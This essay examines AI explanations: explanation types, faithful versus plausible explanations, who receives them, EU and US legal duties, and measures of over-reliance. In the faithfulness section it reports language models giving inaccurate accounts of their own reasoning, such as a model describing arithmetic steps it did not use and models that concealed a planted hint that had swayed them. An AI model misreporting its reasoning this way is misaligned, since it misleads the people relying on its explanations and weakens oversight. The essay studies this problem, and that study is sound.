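# Who AI explanations are for, and whether they change people's decisions

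## What an AI explanation is and how it is meant to improve a decision

Explainable AI is the field of research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Programs of that generation followed rules that people had written, so they could display the rules they had used. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn millions or billions of numerical settings from examples, and nobody can work out the reason for an answer by reading those numbers. Developers therefore add explanations to systems that advise doctors, teachers, lenders and the public, partly in the hope that the explanations will help people notice when the AI is wrong.

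Someone photographs a mole on their arm and submits the picture to an app, which returns one word, "melanoma". *MelanomaNet* (2025), a paper on an AI system that classifies skin lesions, reports that this skin cancer has a five-year survival rate above 99% while it stays in one place and below 30% once it has spread to distant organs. The app's one-word answer is a recommendation, meaning the AI's answer as offered to a person, whether a diagnosis, a dose or a grade. An explanation is anything the app shows with the recommendation to say why the AI gave that answer or why the person should believe it.

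### Six ways to explain one answer

The smallest addition to an AI's prediction is a confidence score, such as "melanoma, 87%". The score gives no reason for the prediction, and some researchers would not call it an explanation because they reserve the word for accounts of a model's inner workings. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, prefer a broader definition that includes information about a system's uncertainty, performance and training data, since users ask about those too. A score of 87% is useful if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 moles with that score are melanomas.

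A heatmap colours a photograph according to how much each part influenced the AI. In *SmartSkin-XAI*, a paper on a skin cancer classifier, red marks the most influential areas, followed by yellow, green and blue. A common technique, Grad-CAM, measures how strongly the "melanoma" score responds to each of the pattern detectors in a late layer of the network, adds up the detectors' maps weighted by those responses, and lays the result over the photograph. If the red patch falls on a shadow beside the mole, the person has reason to doubt the AI's answer. If it falls on the mole, they still don't know whether colour, texture or outline mattered, because all three occupy the same patch of skin. This is why DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, consider heatmaps a poor fit for skin lesions.

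Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much each one influenced the AI's answer, and it suits systems that work from a list of measurements. Dermatologists look for the ABCDE signs of melanoma (asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter, and evolution over time), so a ranking for the mole might put the border first, the colours second and the patient's age last. Two popular methods for calculating importance are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the case, records the AI's answer to each, and fits a weighted sum that imitates those answers. The weights are the importances. SHAP uses a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It credits each feature with the average change in the AI's output when that feature is added to those already included, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

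The app could also show similar past cases. A network represents each image as a list of numbers, and a search can find the training images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this method in an experiment on melanoma diagnosis, with three similar images for each photograph. All three had the diagnosis that the AI had just given. A person who received a mistaken "melanoma" diagnosis therefore saw three melanomas and none of the harmless moles that might have looked just as similar.

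A counterfactual describes what would have had to differ for the AI's answer to change, for example "had the lesion's border been regular, the answer would have been 'harmless'". Methods for producing counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that would alter the answer. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image-generating AI to redraw a picture of a lesion in two versions, both close to the original, one of which a classifier labelled benign and the other malignant. The classifier responds to whatever differs between the two versions.

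Finally, a written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, usually produced by a language model. Xu and colleagues showed lay people one that included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This names a recognised sign of melanoma, and the rationale connects it to the diagnosis, so the reader has very little left to interpret. With a heatmap, the viewer has to work out what a red patch means, and with past cases they have to make the comparison themselves.

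### A report of causes and an argument for the answer

The person with the mole might want to know why the AI answered "melanoma", and might also want to know why anyone should think the mole is a melanoma. People call the answer to either question an explanation, but an answer to the first is a report of what caused the output, while an answer to the second is an argument that the output is right. For a loan, Martens and colleagues give the equivalent questions "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy".

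Researchers have made this distinction under several names. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) contrasts "introspective" explanations, which show the mechanism behind a decision, with "justification" explanations, which discuss the evidence for it. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. The usual terms now are "faithful" and "plausible", as set out by Jacovi and Goldberg in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). A faithful explanation accurately represents the process that produced the AI's answer, while a plausible one is convincing to people.

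A good argument has true premises that support its conclusion, while a plausible one only has to convince its reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader when a doctor would spot the faulty reasoning.

An AI model can give a valid argument for its answer even if it reached that answer another way. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model, while it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got there, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. This was a false account of its computation but a valid argument for the answer: 6 and 9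 make 15, which gives a last digit of 5 and a carried 1, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Anyone can check those steps without understanding neural networks. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that longer written reasoning can also be a valid path to the solution that differs from the computation the model performed.

In the opposite case, an explanation accurately reports bad reasoning, as can happen with skin classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues had two dermatologists compare thousands of redrawn lesions to find out which features influenced five classifiers, two of them consumer phone apps. All five responded to darker pigmentation in the lesion, which dermatologists also look for. Some also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin, or how pink the picture was, which can depend on the lighting and the camera. One of the apps, Scanoma, labelled a benign lesion as melanoma partly because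 the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. An explanation that gave this reason would be accurate but worthless as evidence of cancer. It would still be worth showing, because a user who understood it could discard the recommendation.

Some developers try to design systems whose report of how they reached a decision is also an argument for it. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a classifier that first looks for named signs of melanoma and then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The signs it lists are both the basis for its diagnosis and a reason to agree with it. How the network detects each sign remains hidden, though, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that developers should test any claim that a system explains itself by design.

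The rationales in the study by Xu and colleagues are at the other extreme. An image classifier made every diagnosis. The researchers then gave each diagnosis to GPT-4V, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and asked it only to write the reasons. GPT-4V did not make the diagnosis, so it could not report what had caused it. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote reasons for the wrong diagnosis. The line about the two halves comes from one of these cases, in which the mole was benign.

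Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether language models explain their own answers accurately. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence that presented a wrong option as, for instance, an expert's conclusion. The models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was included. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the models mentioned the added sentence as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. A related problem, described in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), is that on some tasks a simple test of a model's internal activity can detect its final answer before the model has written any reasoning.

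*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model in its tests made that model's behaviour easier for other models to predict. Explanations from the best-performing models corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong. The evidence on whether larger models give more faithful explanations is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that faithfulness rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that the link with size breaks down beyond a modest level of capability. A model's explanation of its own behaviour evidently carries information about causes, but it can leave out the influence that made the answer wrong.

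An explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less when the reader can test the argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. An explanation of a sum counts against the second claim, at least when the reader can redo the steps, because the reader can then check the answer without knowing how the model reached it. A reader who can't redo the steps has to trust the explanation, so its faithfulness matters a great deal. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge has no way of knowing what the prediction is based on.

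### The protective argument in five premises

Martens and colleagues list five purposes of AI explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying its decisions, revealing its faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping people learn. Revealing faulty reasoning is the purpose that would protect a person from the AI's errors, and papers on medical AI often assume that explanations serve it. *Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Malignant Melanoma* (2026), for example, presents transparency as a way for clinicians to critically evaluate an AI's recommendations.

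The person deciding about the mole can follow a wrong recommendation, which is called over-reliance, or reject a right one, which is called under-reliance. Several things have to happen before an explanation can prevent either error. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises earlier three-stage models of this process, in which information leads to understanding and understanding serves the person's goals. The claim that explanations protect people from AI errors has to be broken down further, into five premises.

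1. **The explanation bears on whether the recommendation is right.** Something in it has to differ between right and wrong recommendations. A heatmap that shows red over the mole in both cases fails this test.
2. **The person reads it.** A doctor with a full waiting room may look at the diagnosis and go no further.
3. **The person understands it.** Someone who takes the red area for diseased tissue, when it marks influence on the AI, has looked at the heatmap and misread it.
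4. **The person judges right and wrong recommendations differently because of it.** A reader who finds every rationale convincing, including the ones for wrong diagnoses, does not.
5. **The person acts on that judgement.** A doctor may doubt the AI and refer the patient for surgery anyway, because the clinic's rules require it or because overruling the AI feels risky.

The first premise does not require an explanation to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights show nothing about how the system works, but users would do better with them because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. Similarly, the third premise requires only that the person understand the part of the explanation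 that bears on correctness, not the model itself.

The argument needs all five premises because each step depends on the one before. If the explanation contains nothing that separates right recommendations from wrong ones, even the most careful reader can't use it to tell them apart. If the person skips or misreads the explanation, the information in it can't inform their judgement. If it does inform their judgement but they don't act on it, the decision is the same as it would have been without an explanation. Even when each premise is likely to hold, all five together may not be. If each held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about a third of the time.

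Failure at the fourth premise is the hardest to notice because decisions can become more accurate anyway. Suppose an AI classifies 100 moles as melanoma or harmless and gets 80 right. A person follows 70% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the correct answer, so the person follows 56 right recommendations and rejects 6 wrong ones, for 62 correct decisions. A persuasive explanation then raises agreement to 90% for right and wrong recommendations alike. The person now follows 72 right recommendations and rejects 2 wrong ones, for 74 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen by 12 points, but the person catches only 2 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 6.

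## Who receives explanations and what each of them needs

The five premises describe someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation, but many people who receive explanations are in a different position. An engineer wants to repair the system, a person denied a loan wants the decision changed, and an inspector wants to know whether a company should be using the system. An explanation that helps one of them can be useless to the others.

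### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a simple AI system that gives each loan applicant a score and recommends refusal below 600 points. The average applicant scores 640, and one woman scores 580. Because the system only adds up points, the bank can work out exactly how far each input moved her score from the average. SHAP gives the same figures for an additive system like this one.

| Input | Average applicant | Her record | Effect on her score |
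|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt repayments | $300 | $800 | −50 |
| Months in current job | 48 | 18 | −30 |
| Monthly income | $2,500 | $3,000 | +20 |

Her record contains a mistake. She has worked in the same place for 60 months, but her employer changed owners 18 months ago and the bank's data supplier started counting again from that date. With the correct figure, her time in the job would add 12 points instead of taking off 30, and she would score 622.

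The developer has to find out whether the system works as intended and, if it doesn't, what to fix. The right-hand column suits that purpose. Looking across several thousand refusals, a developer might notice that time in the job counts heavily against people at a handful of companies, all with new owners, and correct the data. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) observe that technical users have fairly uniform needs and mainly want to debug a model, gain insight into it and improve it.

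The loan officer has to decide whether the recommendation is right for this applicant, and then accept or override it. The recorded values help more than the effects, because the officer can check "18 months" against the payslips in the file. A longer list of inputs could easily make that check harder. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 inputs, can't interpret them, and ignores a system that would have improved the bank's lending.

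The applicant wants to know what she can do about the refusal, and the list of effects doesn't help her much. She can't tell from "−50" how much debt she would have to clear, or from "−30" that anyone has made a mistake. To work out that repayments $200 lower would have been enough, she would need to know that the pass mark is 600 and that every $10 of monthly repayments lowers her score by a point. A counterfactual gives her the answer directly: "if your monthly repayments had been $200 lower, the bank would have approved the loan." Martens and colleagues draw the same contrast with an applicant who receives a ranking of 100 features, when one sentence saying that $200 more income would secure the loan would have been enough.

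The counterfactual is true, but following it would mean paying off debt to make up for an error in the bank's data. This kind of explanation suits someone who accepts the decision and wants to do better next time. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the 18-month figure, which she would immediately recognise as wrong.

She also has to rely on the bank's choice of counterfactual, because most refusals have several true ones. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan would have led to approval, but does not mention that being a man would also have done so. Even an honest counterfactual may reveal a threshold that the bank treats as a trade secret.

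An inspector has to decide whether the system is lawful and reliable enough to stay in use, and no explanation of a single refusal can settle that. This woman's table, for example, shows three ordinary inputs and nothing to object to. The inspector needs figures for all applicants, such as how often the system rejects people who would have repaid and whether that rate differs between men and women, along with records of where the data came from and how the bank handles complaints.

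### Where the typologies disagree

Researchers divide the recipients in several ways, and the main dispute is over where to put the applicant. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) name four communities: developers, theorists (who study how neural networks work), ethicists (who include policymakers and critics) and users. In their example of an insurance company with an AI pricing tool, the users include the employee who operates it, the company's director and the clients. They justify this grouping with a distinction from software engineering between verification, which checks whether a system was built correctly and mostly occupies developers and theorists, and validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build and matters more to users and ethicists.

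Liao and Varshney separate decision-makers from impacted groups, whom Preece and colleagues put together. Liao and Varshney also list model developers, business owners and regulators. Decision-makers want to know how far to trust the AI, while impacted groups want to contest its output or find a remedy. The loan example supports this division. The officer and the applicant both care about what the system does, but only the officer can override it. The applicant has to persuade somebody else, so she needs facts that will stand up in an argument. Preece and colleagues partly accept this in a footnote, where they suggest that people subject to decisions may belong with the ethicists instead, depending on how much power they feel they have.

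The typologies also differ on whether one explanation could serve everybody. Preece and colleagues consider the communities' concerns "broadly compatible" and suggest that a single explanation might come in layers, which each reader would open as far as they needed. Martens and colleagues describe partially competing interests, because detail that helps a developer can overwhelm an applicant, and a version simple enough for the applicant may not satisfy a regulator. Layers would deal with that problem, but they would not help where the bank prefers not to disclose something, such as the pass mark or the awkward counterfactual, because the bank decides what goes into them.

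Liao and Varshney also object that roles are too coarse, which applies to their own list as well. A doctor new to a risk-assessment tool wants an overview of how it works, but when treating a patient, the same doctor wants the reasons for that patient's score. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a house seller and an estate agent look at the same predicted price. The seller wants to know how to raise it, and the agent wants to know why it differs from their own estimate. The person with the mole in the earlier example both makes the decision and bears the consequences.

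Liao and Varshney therefore recommend starting from people's questions. Liao and her collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 AI applications, collected more than 50 questions that users ask, and sorted them into nine kinds. The loan officer's question is "why this prediction?", and the applicant's is what would have to change for a different result, which the researchers call "how to be that". Several of the nine kinds concern the system as a whole, so explaining one decision would not answer them.

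### What affected people ask, and what they understand

Those questions came from designers, who were reporting what their users wanted. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people with little or no experience of AI ask questions about a system themselves. The participants included job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half of them considered an algorithm developed to score job-seekers on their chances of finding work, which Austria's public employment agency shelved in 2021 after privacy objections. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors the sleep, movement and eating of older people. Before voting on whether to adopt the system, each participant had 30 minutes to question a researcher, who answered from prepared information. For the last 15 minutes, participants also had a shortened version of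 the designers' question list.

Participants asked 388 questions. Of these, 187 were about the system itself, the largest category, but participants asked many of them, and most of the 43 questions about data, only after seeing the list. They asked some technical questions unprompted. Those considering the employment algorithm wanted to know which features it used and why, and people in both groups asked about its errors and limits. Nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they had seen the list.

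Another 89 questions were about using the system and 69 were about its background, including 18 about why anyone wanted to introduce it. Common explanations, such as heatmaps and rankings of inputs, don't cover an institution's motives, so they would have left those 18 questions unanswered. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis done on them and asked whether they had a right of appeal.

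The answers changed some opinions. A job counsellor asked what the input "regional labour market" meant, learned that it was also a proxy for a person's place of residence, and called it discriminatory. The effect on understanding is much less clear. Four participants said they understood the system better after the questions, six said they understood it less well, 13 reported no change and one declined to answer. Nine became more confident in their vote.

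Participants' ratings of their own understanding are a poor measure here. Only four of the 24 had said at the start that they did not understand the system well, and one who claimed a good understanding attributed it to late-night television programmes about AI. A lower rating may also mean that a person has discovered how much they didn't know. One counsellor began convinced of the employment algorithm's merits and ended up feeling that something was missing, which seems like progress. Other participants tried to leave the judgement to someone else, including one who first wanted to know how the researcher would have voted.

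An earlier experiment by the same group tested understanding more directly. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained the employment algorithm to 30 people with a flowchart that followed a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, from registration to a score. Ten people read written comments on the chart, ten had a researcher talk them through it and could interrupt, and ten used a clickable version. The participants then had to work without the explanation in front of them. They judged whether the algorithm had treated three job-seekers fairly, described how it would handle a fourth, and said why it had ranked a similar fifth person higher. (The fourth was a woman with caring duties and the fifth a man without them.)

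The people who had read the text had the most trouble. The difference was widest between two car mechanics in their twenties who had both done apprenticeships. The one who had read the text called a classification fair because it matched his own opinion. The one who had talked to the researcher argued that the score was too low, that the agency's employee had been unfair in accepting it, and that the employee might be inexperienced. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred text. The study can't give the size of the effect, because each group had only ten people and understanding was judged from interview transcripts. But it suggests that an organisation that meets its duty to explain with a letter risks not being understood.

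Conversation with a trained researcher is expensive, and Schmude and colleagues suggest in the later study that a language model might replace the researcher. They also point out that the model could give wrong answers, which people new to AI would find very hard to spot. A lay person would then risk relying too much on both the decision and the explanation.

Participants in the two studies voted on a proposed system or judged other people's cases. None had received a decision about their own life, so the results cannot establish whether an explanation leads people to appeal, or whether the appeals succeed. The woman with the wrong employment record would need to be told the relevant fact, be able to recognise it as wrong, and have someone at the bank with the authority to act on her complaint. The two studies are relevant only to whether people can recognise such an error.

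### What the law requires, and for whom

The European Union's AI Act gives different recipients different rights, and places duties on two kinds of organisation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a "provider" as an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system in its work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring and for many purposes in hiring and education.

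Articles 13 and 14 are meant for the professionals who use the system. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets a human overseer understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. In the loan example, the software company would have to give the bank a system it could understand, and the bank would have to appoint an officer able to overrule that system.

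These requirements come close to the third, fourth and fifth premises. But the Act requires that oversight be possible, and sets no figure for how many wrong recommendations an overseer should catch. A system could meet every design requirement in Article 14 even if the officer using it approved everything on the screen.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The delay is partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements are late. Only one, on quality management, has appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in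 October 2026.

Inspectors get documents from the system's provider. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. For credit scoring and most of the other listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself and keeps a technical file that national authorities can demand to see. An outside inspector may therefore get involved only after something has gone wrong.

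Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles a loan applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank, as the deployer, must provide the explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision.

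The July amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. The bank therefore already owes its customers an explanation, but the provider has no duty under Article 13 to supply the information behind it until December 2027. The rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so a bank might argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet.

An older European right is less exposed to this uncertainty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of the company's automated credit assessment.

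The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The court tied this to the person's right to challenge an automated decision, so its reading is aimed at applicants who want to contest the result. This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but the court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as one when the lender relies on it heavily.

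In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects the applicant. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender who refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. These must be the reasons the lender actually based its decision on, so the law requires a faithful explanation. But the official commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

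The woman in the example would receive a notice giving her debts and her length of employment as the reasons. After five years in the same job, she might well wonder about the second reason, but the notice need not include the figure of 18 months. If that figure came from a credit bureau, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would entitle her to a free copy of the bureau's report and to dispute its contents. She would find the number she needs there, but only if she requested the report and read it.

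## How to measure whether an explanation improved decisions, and the average effect

To find out whether explanations help its loan officers make better decisions, a bank has to run an experiment. Researchers usually take cases whose correct answers they know, show some participants only the AI's recommendations and others the same recommendations with explanations, and compare the two groups' decisions. The same results can make explanations look helpful or harmful, depending on which measure the researchers compare.

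### An invented experiment

Suppose an AI classifies 200 photographs, each showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole, and gets 160 right. People working without the AI get 125 right, or 62.5%. They are equally accurate on the photographs the AI gets right (100 of 160) and those it gets wrong (25 of 40).

Other people see the AI's recommendation for each photograph, without an explanation. They agree with 120 of the 160 right recommendations and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. They reject the other 20 wrong ones, so they make 140 correct decisions out of 200, or 70%. Another group sees explanations as well, and agrees with 144 of the right recommendations and 29 of the wrong ones. They reject the other 11 wrong ones, so they make 155 correct decisions, or 77.5%.

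Explanations have raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. But accuracy mixes two kinds of mistake, which researchers can also count separately:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

With explanations, under-reliance falls from 25% to 10%, and over-reliance rises from 50% to 72.5%. People agree with the AI more often, and because it is usually right, they make more correct decisions but catch fewer of its errors, as with the 100 moles in the first section.

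More agreement would make their decisions worse if the AI were less accurate. Suppose people respond in the same way to an AI that is right in 100 of the 200 cases. Without explanations, they follow 75 right recommendations and reject 50 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 62.5%. With explanations, they follow 90 right ones and reject 27 or 28 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to about 59%. With either AI, explanations raise agreement with right recommendations by 15 percentage points and with wrong ones by 22.5. The gain and the loss cancel out when the AI is right 60% of the time, and researchers can calculate a break-even point like this for real experiments.

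A company could therefore test its explanations with an accurate AI, find that they improve decisions, and then sell the system to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. If the AI makes more mistakes there, the same explanations could make the doctors' decisions worse.

### Allowing for what people would have decided anyway

An over-reliance rate of 50% seems to mean that the AI misled people half the time when it was wrong. But people who never saw the AI misclassified 15 of the same 40 photographs, or 37.5%. The AI is responsible only for the excess:

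over-reliance due to the AI = over-reliance rate − error rate on the same cases without AI

By this measure, bare recommendations misled people in 12.5% of the cases the AI got wrong, and recommendations with explanations misled them in 35%. The harm nearly tripled, although the uncorrected rate rose by less than half. The subtraction is also needed to compare groups. Suppose students and dermatologists both agree with half of an AI's wrong recommendations. If the students would have made 45% of those errors alone and the dermatologists only 10%, the AI harmed the dermatologists' decisions much more.

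In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to studies that count agreement as reliance, since a person may have reached the same answer independently. The usual remedy is to ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's recommendation and let them revise. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer.

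For numerical answers, they calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a teacher gives an essay 60 marks, the AI recommends 80, and the teacher settles on 75, the teacher has moved 15 of the 20 marks towards the AI's recommendation, so the weight is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the teacher ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that the teacher adopted its mark. The weight is undefined when the teacher's first mark is the same as the AI's, because the divisor is zero. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. If the essay deserved 65, the teacher should have given the AI's mark a weight of 0.25.

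Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that do take correctness into account. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions, which amount to two fractions:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

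Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whom the person trusted. In the invented experiment, suppose that everyone's first answers are as accurate as those of people working alone, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI confirms. The person is then wrong at first and the AI right on 60 photographs. People switch to the AI's answer on 20 of these without explanations and on 44 with them, so relative AI reliance rises from 33% to 73%. On the 25 photographs where only the person is right at first, people keep their answer 20 times without explanations and 11 times with them, so relative self-reliance falls from 80% to 44%.

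*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar result from a real experiment. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that used only features, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The intervals were wide (1.0% to 24.6% for the fall in relative self-reliance), so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

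The two fractions also determine accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a formula that, in these terms, comes to:

accuracy = hA + h(1 − A) × relative self-reliance + (1 − h)A × relative AI reliance

Here h is the person's accuracy alone and A is the AI's. The formula assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. With h = 0.625 and A = 0.8, it gives 70% without explanations and 77.5% with them, as before.

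Asking people for a first answer may change how they decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the recommendation. An experiment that asks for first answers may therefore find less over-reliance than would occur in a clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

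Researchers also use different names for the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes one scheme that calls giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one "appropriate reliance" and another that calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Readers who compare studies therefore need to check how each fraction is defined.

### Sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. In *Beyond AI advice*, following a right recommendation counts as a hit and following a wrong one as a false alarm. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

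d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 75% into 0.67 and 90% into 1.28.

The model behind the formula assumes that each recommendation seems more or less convincing to the person, who agrees whenever it seems convincing enough. Right recommendations are more convincing than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. If convincingness follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A useful explanation moves the curves apart. An explanation that makes every recommendation more convincing by the same amount shifts both curves together, so people agree more often but are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

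Without explanations, the participants in the example have a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so d′ is 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. With explanations, the rates are 90% and 72.5%, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.60 = 0.68. People who never see the AI have a d′ of 0.64, since their own answers match 62.5% of its right recommendations and 37.5% of its wrong ones. Neither the recommendations nor the explanations make people appreciably better at telling the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

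| Measure | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 70% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 62.5% | about 59% |
| Under-reliance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 72.5% |
| Over-reliance due to the AI | 12.5% | 35% |
| Relative AI reliance | 33% | 73% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 44% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.67 | 0.68 |

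d′ can be hard to estimate. If a participant rejects every wrong recommendation, the false-alarm rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A larger problem is that experiments often include few AI errors. When a participant sees only six wrong recommendations, a single decision changes the false-alarm rate by about 17 percentage points.

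The d′ model can also separate the accuracy people lose by agreeing too rarely from the accuracy they lose by being unable to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this separation by comparing participants with an ideally rational person facing the same task. In the invented experiment, someone with a d′ of 0.68 who agreed as often as they should would follow 99% of the right recommendations and 95% of the wrong ones, and be correct about 80% of the time. People without explanations reached 70%, so they lost about 10 points by agreeing too rarely, and explanations recovered most of that loss. An instruction to trust the AI would have recovered as much. Getting well beyond 80% requires a higher d′. With a d′ of 2, the best possible accuracy would be about 89%.

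This leads to a stricter test, which is whether a person with an AI does better than either would alone:

synergy = accuracy of person with AI − accuracy of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher

In the example, people with explanations score 77.5%, 15 points better than people alone but 2.5 points worse than the AI alone. On accuracy alone, the clinic should let the AI decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, point out that improving on the person alone can still be the relevant goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as when the law requires a loan officer to oversee a system. But the law requires an overseer in order to catch errors, so the over-reliance rate and d′ come closer to measuring whether the officer is doing the job.

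All these measures require a single recommendation and a single right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with language models often have neither. A model may give good arguments for each of two options, or a mostly accurate answer with a gap in its logic, and the person may accept one part and reject another over several exchanges. The researchers suggest planting errors in answers to see whether people notice, recording whether people check sources, and comparing drafts before and after the model's help. These methods could help measure over-reliance in written work, but most evidence so far comes from tasks with a fixed set of options.

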